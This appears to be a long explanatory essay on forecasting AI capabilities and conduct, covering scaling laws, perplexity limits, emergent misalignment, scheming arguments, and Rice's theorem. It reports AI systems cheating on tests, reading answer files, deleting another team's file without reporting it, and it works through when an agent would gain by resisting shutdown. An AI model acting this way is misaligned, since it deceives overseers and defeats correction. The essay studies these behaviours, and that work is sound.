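Kaplan's team had concluded that builders with more compute should enlarge the network much faster than the data, but Hoffmann's team found that both should grow at the same rate. According to the formula, a network four times as large as Chinchilla, trained on a quarter of the data, would use the same compute but have a loss of 1.992. A balanced design could reach that loss with slightly more than half the compute. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms Hoffmann's advice and reviews studies that traced the disagreement to details such as which parameters Kaplan's team counted and how carefully it tuned networks of different sizes.

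Hoffmann's fitted constants were wrong. His team had used three methods, and the one that fitted the formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although the other two agreed with the 20 that Chinchilla used. Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colours in a published graph, fitted the formula again and got about 20. One of the original researchers confirmed that the mistake came from averaging the fitting errors instead of adding them up, which made the fitting program stop too early. The paper had also rounded one exponent too heavily. Its range of uncertainty was so narrow that justifying it would have taken about 600,000 training runs, and the team probably had fewer than 500.

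For Chinchilla, the original constants give a loss of 1.921 instead of 1.974, a difference of less than 3 per cent. But the amount of data needed per parameter differs by a factor of 3.5 between the two sets of constants.

This kind of prediction can work over a long range. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. But such predictions depend on careful fitting. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched for versions of the formula that matched four sets of training runs from earlier papers at least as well as the standard fit. They then extended these versions to 300 times the compute of the largest run. The compute needed to reach a given loss differed between versions by a factor of 14 in one set and 146 in another. Some of this difference arose because a standard fitting procedure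 often misses the best fit. But even in an artificial example where two fits were within 1 per cent of the best possible, their predictions differed by a factor of 75.

These factors are so large partly because loss falls slowly as compute grows. In the Chinchilla example, lowering loss by 0.01, or half a per cent, takes about 45 per cent more compute. The formula can therefore predict the next system's loss well and still be nearly useless for estimating the compute needed to reach a much lower loss.

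Small experiments can also mislead when they are badly tuned. Every training run has settings, called *hyperparameters*, such as how much the program changes the network's numbers at each step. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to networks of 4 to 34 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards, and tested them on one of 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, they could see no scaling law. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Larger networks are less sensitive to these settings. The share of combinations that came close to the best result rose from 8 per cent at 4 million parameters to 28 per cent at 134 million.

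A scaling law also describes only one recipe. If builders find better data or a better network design, the constants change, and the formula doesn't predict when that will happen. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, studied the losses of 13 OpenAI systems on a fixed body of code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Forecasting that change would have required knowing how much OpenAI was about to improve its recipe or increase its spending. Outsiders often don't even know how much compute a system took to train. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in December that people tend to overestimate it, and that most Claude systems released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026),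 a Chinese news report, he said these included systems that had advanced the frontier.

### From loss to benchmark scores

People buy an AI system for what it can do rather than for its loss, so builders want to know how it will score on *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues drew attention to tasks on which small systems did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called these abilities *emergent*. If abilities really appear this way, builders can't predict them from the results of small systems.

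Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the choice of score can produce the jump. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. A system that gets each token right 80 per cent of the time gets 11 per cent of the answers right. At 90 per cent it gets 35 per cent right, and at 99 per cent it gets 90 per cent right. Scoring each token separately would have shown steady progress. Later work found that this explains some of the jumps, but that some tasks still show jumps under smoother scores.

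Luck in training may account for other skills that seem to emerge suddenly. Each run starts from random numbers set by a *seed*, so two runs with the same design but different seeds produce different networks. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained many small networks that differed only in their seeds. On some tasks, the networks split into a group that had learned the skill and a group that had not. Suppose that 20 per cent of runs learn a skill at one size and 80 per cent learn it at the next. A developer who trains one system of each size has a 64 per cent chance of seeing a failure followed by a success, and may well call the skill emergent, even though the larger size only raised the odds of learning it. Developers can seldom afford to train the largest systems more than once to check.

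Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from a 2024 study and found that performance followed a smooth, predictable curve on only 18 of them, or 39 per cent. On the others, performance got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped, showed no trend or was too noisy to interpret.

Predictability also depended on how the experiments were set up. On a test of common sense, scores rose and fell in one research group's experiments but improved steadily in another's, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices. Changing the text used to measure the loss could also change which of two training datasets appeared better for a task. Some of the irregularity reflects limited data. One reading test seemed to show no trend in one group's results because the group's systems covered too narrow a range of losses, but a trend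 appeared in the other group's results, which covered a wider range. Lourie and colleagues accept that better measurement methods may make more tasks predictable, so the figure of 39 per cent describes current practice rather than a limit.

Average performance across many tasks is easier to predict than performance on a single task. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) cites earlier work in which researchers could predict overall benchmark performance from compute, although results on individual tasks were noisy. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) takes advantage of this by using the standard benchmark scores of many developers' systems to predict how those systems will do on other tasks. Such predictions can help a company decide whether a larger system is worth the money,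 but they are much less useful for judging whether the system will have one particular ability, such as breaking into a computer network.

However, Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues found in 2025 that systems with the same loss have the same abilities, whatever their size or architecture, as long as their pretraining data are the same. Lourie and colleagues rely on this finding in their work on small networks. It is compatible with abilities being hard to predict from loss, because two systems with a loss of 2.0 could match each other on every task without giving anyone a way to tell what a system with a loss of 1.9 will be able to do.

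### Ability gained after pretraining

These results concern pretraining, but developers now get much of a system's ability from a later stage called *reinforcement learning*. The system attempts tasks, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests, and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. N and D, as Hoffmann's team defined them, do not cover this stage.

Reinforcement learning has its own scaling laws, with a different shape. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted S-shaped curves to experiments that used more than 400,000 hours of graphics processor time. Performance rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. For stable training methods, the curve was regular enough to predict the results of a single run of 100,000 processor-hours. But methods levelled off at different heights, so a curve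 fitted to one is little help in predicting another. The predicted score was also for problems of the same kind as those in training.

Epoch AI finds that the best score on its Capabilities Index grew almost twice as fast in the last two years as in the two before. Growth sped up in April 2024, at about the time developers turned to reinforcement learning and to systems that reason at length before they answer. A forecast for that period based on pretraining alone would have been too low.

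### From benchmark scores to real work

A benchmark measures progress less well as systems approach its maximum score. The newsletter Understanding AI describes how this happened to MMLU, a well-known test of general knowledge. GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent in 2020, GPT-4 86.4 per cent, and GPT-4.1 90.2 per cent in 2025. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a system that gave the right answer to every question would not score much above 93 per cent. The gain of less than four points in the two years after GPT-4 therefore doesn't show that AI had nearly stopped improving.

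Equal gains in a benchmark score can also mean very unequal gains in usefulness. If a job has a hundred stages and every one has to go right, a system that succeeds at 98 per cent of single stages finishes the job 13 per cent of the time, and one that succeeds at 99 per cent finishes it 37 per cent of the time. The two would score almost the same on a benchmark of single stages. The calculation changes if the system can notice its mistakes and go back, a skill that a test of single stages doesn't measure.

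Most benchmarks also pose problems that are already defined and have checkable answers. Real work often starts with deciding what the problem is, and people may not find out for months whether the answer was right. A high score therefore doesn't show how well a system would do such work. The scaling studies described above predict loss or test scores, and none predicts the quality of ordinary office work.

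### Perplexity as a yardstick for limits

In late 2026 OpenAI returned to loss as a measure because of the weakness of benchmarks. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argues that the many techniques behind modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. He therefore wants developers to track perplexity and use it in shared safety standards. They would agree on a series of limits and cross each one only after their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea of agreed limits in an essay on 30 November, with perplexity as the suggested measure.

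Pachocki published losses for OpenAI's models, measured on internal code that the company keeps out of training. They can't be compared with the 1.974 above because the text is different. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and reports that OpenAI's systems began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76.

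Jared Kaplan, who had led the 2020 study of scaling laws, replied for Anthropic on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's losses in return. He called loss an excellent research tool, good for forecasting how strong a system will be after pretraining, but objected to using it as a limit.

The main weakness of using loss to predict ability is that it doesn't reflect what a system gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have about the same loss, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal index of ability, as Lorica (2026) also points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first and allowed o3, the more capable system.

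Kaplan also argues that the measure is easy to game. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, the argument is that a developer could change the training, at almost no cost, so that the loss looked worse while the system stayed just as able. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov gives the extreme example of a system that assigns zero probability to the letter Z. Its loss is infinite on any text that contains a Z, because −ln 0 is infinite, but it could still be brilliant at everything else. Ivanov grants that developers might find less silly versions.

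Kaplan still worries that limiting only pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more likely to produce systems that act against their builders' intentions.

Ivanov tried to measure how much AI progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. He took 19 reasoning systems with publicly downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and estimated how their scores on Epoch AI's index depend on perplexity and release date. Among systems with the same perplexity, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best downloadable systems improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52 per cent of the progress continued without a change in perplexity (the 95 per cent range is 35 to 75). If leading companies' systems behave similarly, a limit could at most halve the pace. It would probably do less, because developers would move money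 and staff into whatever the limit didn't cover. Ivanov is not sure that the result applies to those companies, and he doesn't think it makes the limit a bad proposal.

OpenAI's history suggests that the share can be much higher than half. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in loss. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's loss would have allowed most of what OpenAI achieved in those years.

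Since February the mismatch has reversed. Loss has been falling seven times as fast as before, but scores on two benchmark indices have shown no such break. METR researchers offered a hypothesis to explain this on 5 December, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. They suggested that AI systems differ in how well they use a long output, which perplexity doesn't capture because it scores one token at a time. Ord has also suggested that the break may be partly an artefact, because OpenAI measures loss on code and has trained its recent systems more heavily on code. Ivanov's results count somewhat against that, since he got much the same answer whether he measured perplexity on code or on ordinary web pages.

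Comparing loss between companies is harder still, because Anthropic and OpenAI each measure it on their own private code. A loss of 0.8 at one company does not mean the same as 0.8 at the other, and no outsider can check either figure. A shared test text would help, but developers would have to keep it out of their training data. Kaplan would keep loss as one measure among several, alongside the ability of finished systems, their skill at evading monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

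Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the pace of 2022 to 2025, and less than five months at the pace since February. But Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who commented on OpenAI's chart that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI learned that a loss of 0.76 was enough for new mathematics by building a system with that loss and giving it the problems.

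## Predicting aims and conduct from the training recipe

Even a developer that could predict exactly what its next AI system will be able to do would not know how the system will use those abilities. A system that can write a working program can usually also write one that merely fools the tests, and we can't predict which it will submit from forecasts of loss or benchmark scores. We also need to know what the system aims at, or at least how it tends to behave, and how training produces those tendencies.

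### Bostrom's three grounds

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) starts from the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding the means to an end. A machine could be very skilled at these and care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach. If he is right, we can infer very little about what a system will try to do from how capable it is. He still thinks we can predict a superintelligent machine's aims from what its designers intended, what it inherits from a human template, and the means that most goals require.

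The argument from design assumes that the designers can build an agent that stably pursues the goal they chose. If they can, and we know who they will be and what they want, we can predict what goal the agent will pursue, even if we can't predict its individual moves.

Developers don't build goals into current systems so directly. They reward some behaviour and discourage other behaviour in training, then give the finished system written instructions. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested how well such instructions work by giving 22 AI systems 23 cybersecurity tasks under three different sets of instructions. With the ordinary instructions, the rate of cheating was 33.0 per cent. Some systems searched the internet for published solutions, and some read the answers in the test's own files. With the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant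 failure, the rate fell to 8.5 per cent. But stricter wording made four of the systems cheat more. Knowing what the designers wanted would therefore have predicted the average change but not how each system behaved. Training affects behaviour more powerfully than instructions do, so this tests only part of Bostrom's argument.

Bostrom uses "inheritance" for the idea that a machine copied from a human brain might keep that person's motives. He warns that the copying, or later improvements to the machine, could corrupt them. Nobody has built an AI system this way. Language systems learn from human writing, which is a much looser template than one person's brain because it records every kind of motive. Developers then train the systems further.

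Even so, this looser inheritance has led to at least one successful prediction. Psychologists have found that people break a rule more readily after they see others break it with approval. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, predicted that AI systems, because they are trained on human text, would likewise copy a teammate's cheat more often if it was labelled as accepted. They copied it much more often. But most of them also copied a cheat labelled as rejected, and one system never copied either, so the comparison with people accounts for only part of their conduct.

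Bostrom's remaining argument requires the least information about the recipe. Some means are useful for almost any end, so we may be able to predict that an agent will pursue them even if we don't know its final goal. An agent that wants something in the future can usually do more to bring it about if it still exists then, so it has a reason to preserve itself. It also has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goals. According to Bostrom, these motives don't have to be urges like our own. People don't normally have a drive to fill in their tax returns, but they do it to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other plans.

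This argument assumes that the system has final goals about the future and chooses its actions to achieve them. A system that aims only to finish the present conversation has little reason to care what happens afterwards. Even agents that do plan ahead may share a reason to keep running and still act differently. Suppose an agent has a 90 per cent chance of reaching its goal if it keeps running and a 20 per cent chance if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to stay on. If resistance would succeed only one time in ten, and a failed attempt would ruin the goal, resisting gives the agent a 9 per cent chance and complying gives it 20. It therefore does better by complying, but would do better by resisting if it became good enough at it.

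### Two aims that fit the same training

All three arguments face the difficulty that systems with different aims can earn the same rewards in training. For example, a developer might train a system on 1,000 programming tasks and reward every program that passes its tests. Training might produce a system that tries to write what the customer asked for, or one that tries to pass the tests. If all the tests are correct and the two systems are equally skilled, both earn 1,000 rewards, and the developer can't tell them apart. They behave differently only when a test is faulty and a correct program would fail it.

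If ten of the training tests are faulty, the system that tries to pass tests still earns 1,000 rewards, while the one that serves the customer earns 990. Training then favours the aim the developer didn't want.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) called a training recipe *underspecified* if it can produce many systems that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. Even when all the tests are correct, such systems can behave very differently on data of another kind. The paper showed this with examples from image recognition, medicine and language processing, in which the systems often differed only in their random seeds. The seed can also affect whether a network learns a skill at all.

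In 2019, Thomas McCoy and colleagues reported training 100 copies of a language network to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All of them scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on the standard test. The researchers then tested whether the networks could tell that "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On sentences of this type, the scores ranged from 0 to 66 per cent. All 100 networks had the same training recipe, so nobody could have used it to predict one network's score.

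More varied training can narrow the range of possible systems. The developer in the programming example could add tasks with faulty tests and reward the system for reporting the fault. That would separate the two aims, but only in the kinds of situations the developer thought to include.

### Narrow training, broad effects

Early in 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that training an AI on one subject can change its conduct on many others. They *fine-tuned* OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning that they trained the finished system further on a small set of examples. In each of the 6,000 examples, a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied a program with a security hole, without mentioning it. The researchers then asked the fine-tuned system questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, including some that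 said AI should enslave people. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The researchers found this effect by accident and named it *emergent misalignment*.

In one control experiment, the user asked for insecure code for a class on computer security, while the assistant's replies stayed the same. Training on these examples produced almost no misalignment. The original examples fit at least two descriptions: an assistant that writes insecure code, and an assistant that is willing to harm its user. The classroom request makes the second description much less plausible. Emergent misalignment therefore looks like underspecification in which training often settles on the broader description.

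Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found a possible mechanism inside the network. Fine-tuning on bad examples strengthened a pattern of activity they called a "toxic persona", which was most active on text about morally questionable characters. The system gave more misaligned answers when they artificially strengthened the pattern and fewer when they suppressed it. Further training on a few hundred good examples was enough to undo the misalignment.

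Later experiments gave conflicting results about which systems are susceptible. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open systems, and mainly in those with more than 200 billion parameters. The correlation between size and severity was 0.67, so size accounts for about 45 per cent of the variation. But Edward Turner and colleagues (2025) produced the effect in a network with only half a billion parameters with other training examples, such as bad medical advice. A rule based on size can therefore fail when the training data change.

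The length of training may be more useful to a developer. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, systems learn the narrow task before they become misaligned. In most cases, stopping training early avoided the misalignment and kept more than 90 per cent of task performance.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules to find a network that fitted the narrow examples just as well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no strong case of one. In their experiment, the data seem to have determined broad conduct more tightly than the idea of underspecification suggests. Early stopping is compatible with this result, because a network whose training stops early usually fits its examples less closely. The team could also use the network's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its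 answer would be afterwards.

*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tries to predict an AI system's failures from its training recipe, using language models as forecasters. Each test question names a system, a set of training data and a type of failure, and asks whether fine-tuning on that data would increase the failure more than harmless fine-tuning would. Some methods ask a leading system directly, some ask the target system to predict its own behaviour, and some give the forecaster results from weaker systems trained on the same data. The paper's main method did significantly better than chance, and its forecasts helped a filter remove harmful training data more accurately. Doing better than chance is a low standard for a safety decision, but a developer can get these forecasts while there is still time to change the data, and they concern an effect that had surprised its discoverers only a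 year and a half earlier.

### Counting the aims that training allows

Betley's team trained models on bad examples, but a more pessimistic argument holds that even good examples will probably produce bad aims, because many more bad aims than good ones fit them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this argument in a 2023 report on *scheming*, in which an AI system behaves well during training so that it can gain power and pursue other aims later.

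The argument builds on Bostrom's idea that agents with different goals often have reason to pursue the same means. A system that isn't a schemer needs fairly specific goals to earn a high reward in training. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because almost any such goal gives it a reason to do well in training and wait. More kinds of schemer than of non-schemer therefore earn a high reward, so other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

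*counting arguments in ai safety* gives the general form of such arguments: if we draw from a space with many more Xs than Ys, we will probably get an X, unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. A little algebra shows how much depends on that condition. Let $N_s$ be the number of kinds of schemer that would do well in training and $N_o$ the number of other kinds of system that would. Let $w_s$ and $w_o$ be the average chances that training arrives at any particular one of each. Then

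$$P(\text{schemer}) = \frac{N_s w_s}{N_s w_s + N_o w_o}$$

Counting the kinds of system that training could produce don't tell us how likely a schemer is unless we also estimate how much likelier training is to arrive at one kind than another. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of schemer for every kind of non-schemer. If training is equally likely to arrive at any kind, the chance of a schemer is 99.9 per cent. If training is 1,000 times likelier to arrive at any given kind of non-schemer than any given kind of schemer, the chance is 50 per cent, and if it is a million times likelier, the chance is 0.1 per cent.

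Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, attack the assumption that the weights are roughly equal. They point out that the same reasoning would show neural networks can't learn arithmetic. In one experiment, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums. Almost every rule that fits the examples gives arbitrary answers to the other problems, and would get only about 5,000 of the 100 million right by luck. If training picked among these rules at random, the network would have been useless on new problems.

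Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do well on the training data and badly on everything else. These networks did no better than chance on new data, although their parameters were often close to those of networks that did well. Ordinary training avoids such networks, so it must be strongly biased toward some solutions over others.

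Belrose and Pope also object to the *principle of indifference*, the rule that we should give every possibility the same probability if we have no reason to favour one, because the result depends on how we divide the possibilities. If we count the six faces of a die, each gets a probability of one sixth. But if we count every angle at which the die could come to rest, we should expect it to end up balanced on a corner or an edge nearly every time.

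Carlsmith told Belrose and Pope that he relies more on a "hazy" version of the counting argument: there seem to be many ways for a system to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless somebody explains why training would avoid it. His report estimated a chance of about 25 per cent that scheming would arise in goal-directed systems trained by ordinary methods and sophisticated enough to scheme. Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning could have been applied to networks memorising their training data, and would have been wrong.

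Their reply refutes the version with equal weights. It is less convincing as evidence about aims, because the arithmetic experiment compares networks that generalise with networks that don't. In the programming example, the system that serves the customer and the system that tries to pass tests both generalise to new tasks, so we can't use a strong preference for solutions that generalise to predict which aim training will produce.

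Belrose and Pope would object to treating a network's aim as a separate thing. They expect training to produce a collection of habits that different situations trigger, with "goal" as our summary of the resulting behaviour. On this view, we can predict a system's aims by studying the behaviour in its training data. Counting goals makes sense if a network has something like a slot for its goal and an engine that pursues whatever is in the slot, but they think this design is wasteful because the network would have to keep information that is useless for its present task.

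That prediction assumes that conduct in new situations will resemble conduct in training in ways we can recognise beforehand. Belrose and Pope acknowledge that we don't yet know which habits will dominate in unfamiliar situations. In Betley's experiment, the misaligned answers followed a pattern in the training data, but someone who had read all 6,000 programs might well have expected nothing worse than insecure code.

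They also argue that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, whereas a schemer would have to change its conduct dramatically in response to a subtle cue. This argument is less reassuring in light of experiments from late 2026, which did not involve scheming but showed that a small cue can greatly change a trained system's conduct.

### Cheating by developer and by surroundings

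The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security startup Gray Swan, compares how often 20 AI systems cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, at the other end of the range, cheated in 62.8 per cent, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. In one case, an AI system that had to free storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and did not report it.

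The developer's name has some predictive value, since OpenAI and Anthropic built all seven systems with the lowest rates. But systems from the same developer differ. Google's Gemini 4 systems had rates between 8.0 and 19.5 per cent, far below Gemini 3.8 Flash's. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had a rate of 14.1 per cent, and Claude Opus 5.5 had 4.1 per cent (confidence interval 1.2 to 7.8). Outsiders can't trace these differences to particular design parameters, because developers keep most of their recipes secret.

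The figures also depend on what testers count as cheating and how much of it they catch. The UK AI Security Institute uses a language model to look for cheating in the records of its tests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats these figures as lower bounds, because the language model may miss some cases.

Vaid's experiments show how much an AI system's conduct can vary without any change to the system. They used programming problems much like the example above. One test was faulty, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. The system could follow this rule by submitting correct code that failed the test, or by reporting the fault. In some experiments it worked alone, and in others it could read a record of its teammates' work. The table gives results from several experiments.

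| What the AI system could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

Teams also began to cheat without an example to copy. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 per cent of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. With an empty record, 30 of 68 systems working alone cheated when they received that sentence, while only 4 of 68 team members cheated without it.

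Warnings from honest teammates about the faulty test could reduce the cheating. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. A warning had much less effect once the record had labelled the cheat as accepted, and 82 per cent still cheated.

Closely related experiments differed on whether cheating persists, so either result alone would have been a poor guide to the other. Systems that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation at a rate of 70 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for the others. In networks of 256 systems, where cheats were not labelled as accepted, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but all 3,055 systems followed the rule on the second.

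Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases when an accepted cheat was in view. But Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier system, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats from its teammates' code far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did. The ranking of systems may therefore depend on the setting, and neither a system's developer nor its conduct in one test reliably predicts its conduct in another.

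### Forecasting rare behaviour from smaller tests

Opus 5.5's clean record in Vaid's experiment doesn't show that it never cheats in that setting. A system that cheats 1.2 per cent of the time has a 36 per cent chance of completing 84 runs without cheating. That rate is the low end of the confidence interval that Faisal reports for Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's tasks. Small tests are even less informative about dangerous behaviour that might occur once in a million conversations. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reviews a growing set of methods for estimating how often such behaviour occurs. These methods start from a finished system instead of its training recipe, and some of their forecasts have been good.

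Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a language system can answer the same query differently each time. A query that the system refuses 9,999 times in 10,000 still has a small, measurable chance of getting a harmful answer, which they call the query's *elicitation probability*. A developer can measure this probability for each query in a small test, see how the highest values rise as the test gets larger, and extend the trend.

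Let $p_n$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. For large n, the method assumes that

$$\log_{10}\frac{1}{p_n} = K n^{-d}$$

and estimates K and d from the ten riskiest queries in the test. Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. The left side has fallen from 6 to 4, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies it by two thirds. It will be about 2.67 at 10,000 queries and 1.78 at 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 queries should therefore produce the harmful answer about once in 60 attempts, although the developer may not have seen a single harmful answer in the test.

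Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The functional form mattered here too. In forecasting the share of queries that would be especially risky, the method was off by an average factor of about six or seven. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries, instead of a line to the riskiest ones, was typically off by a factor of at least 2,000. Unlike people who forecast the growth of AI, the researchers could check which form was right by generating the larger set of queries.

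They also forecast how often systems would choose to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy themselves elsewhere, some of which Bostrom predicts in his argument about shared means. These forecasts were fairly accurate, but the systems were answering multiple-choice questions and might act differently in an open-ended task. All the forecasts also assume that people will send the same kinds of query after release as in the test, which isn't true of an attacker who learns from failed attempts.

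Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, make OpenAI's tests more realistic by reusing conversations that users had with an earlier system. They remove the earlier system's last reply and have the new system write one instead. Automated graders count the bad replies to forecast how the new system will behave. After release, the researchers check the forecast by applying the same graders to the new system's real conversations.

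The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 84 per cent of the time for types of misconduct whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. On the types that OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts also covered, the simulation was right 92 per cent of the time, while predictions from those prompts were right 54 per cent of the time. The correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous system. Many rates had hardly changed, so that assumption was often nearly correct. The simulation did better on the rates that had changed most.

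The simulation's worst error concerned a form of cheating that OpenAI calls "calculator hacking". The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but GPT-5.4 produced 35.2, about 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues found that changes in what users asked for explained little of their largest errors. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as in how the system's tools behaved. They calculate that with a perfect simulated environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The environment will be harder to reproduce for AI systems that work in teams, because each system's environment includes what the others have just done.

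## What mathematics rules out

Better test environments would improve forecasts of misconduct, but some people use mathematics to argue that other predictions about AI must fail however good the methods become. The mathematics is mostly sound, but it rules out less than they often conclude.

### No checker for every program

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no method can correctly determine, in finite time and for every possible program, whether the program has a given behaviour, such as printing the number 7 at some point. The theorem applies to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

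The proof relies on an earlier result of Turing's about the *halting problem*, which is to decide whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a program H always decided this correctly. We could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code, then runs forever if H predicts that D will stop and stops if H predicts that D will run forever. H would be wrong about D, so no such H can exist.

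Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply Rice's reasoning to harm. They take any program T, which does no harm itself, and any input I, and build a new program with two steps:

```
run T on input I
harm humans
```

The program reaches the second line only if T stops, so a method that could always determine whether such programs do harm could also determine whether any given T stops. Turing showed that no method can do this for every T.

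Suppose that T tries the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stops if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. To find out whether the program is harmful, a checker would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, the unsolved claim from 1742 that no such number exists. But if T looks for an even prime greater than 2, it is easy to prove the program harmless, because 2 divides every even number. Rice's theorem allows any number of proofs like this and rules out only a single method that works for all programs.

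Alfonseca and colleagues apply this theorem to AI by assuming that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program, with the state of the world as its input. They conclude that nobody can compute whether such a machine needs containing. The Max Planck Society announced the result under the headline *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, which goes well beyond the theorem.

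In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge point out that engineers want to check particular programs, and can write them in ways that make checking easier. They also reject the assumption that an AI system would run any program, because builders could design one that doesn't. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program too, but we don't conclude that people are unpredictable in principle.

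Builders could also run only programs that come with a proof of safety. They would reject some harmless programs but never approve a harmful one, as long as the proofs were correct and covered every kind of harm. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the builders don't need to classify every program correctly.

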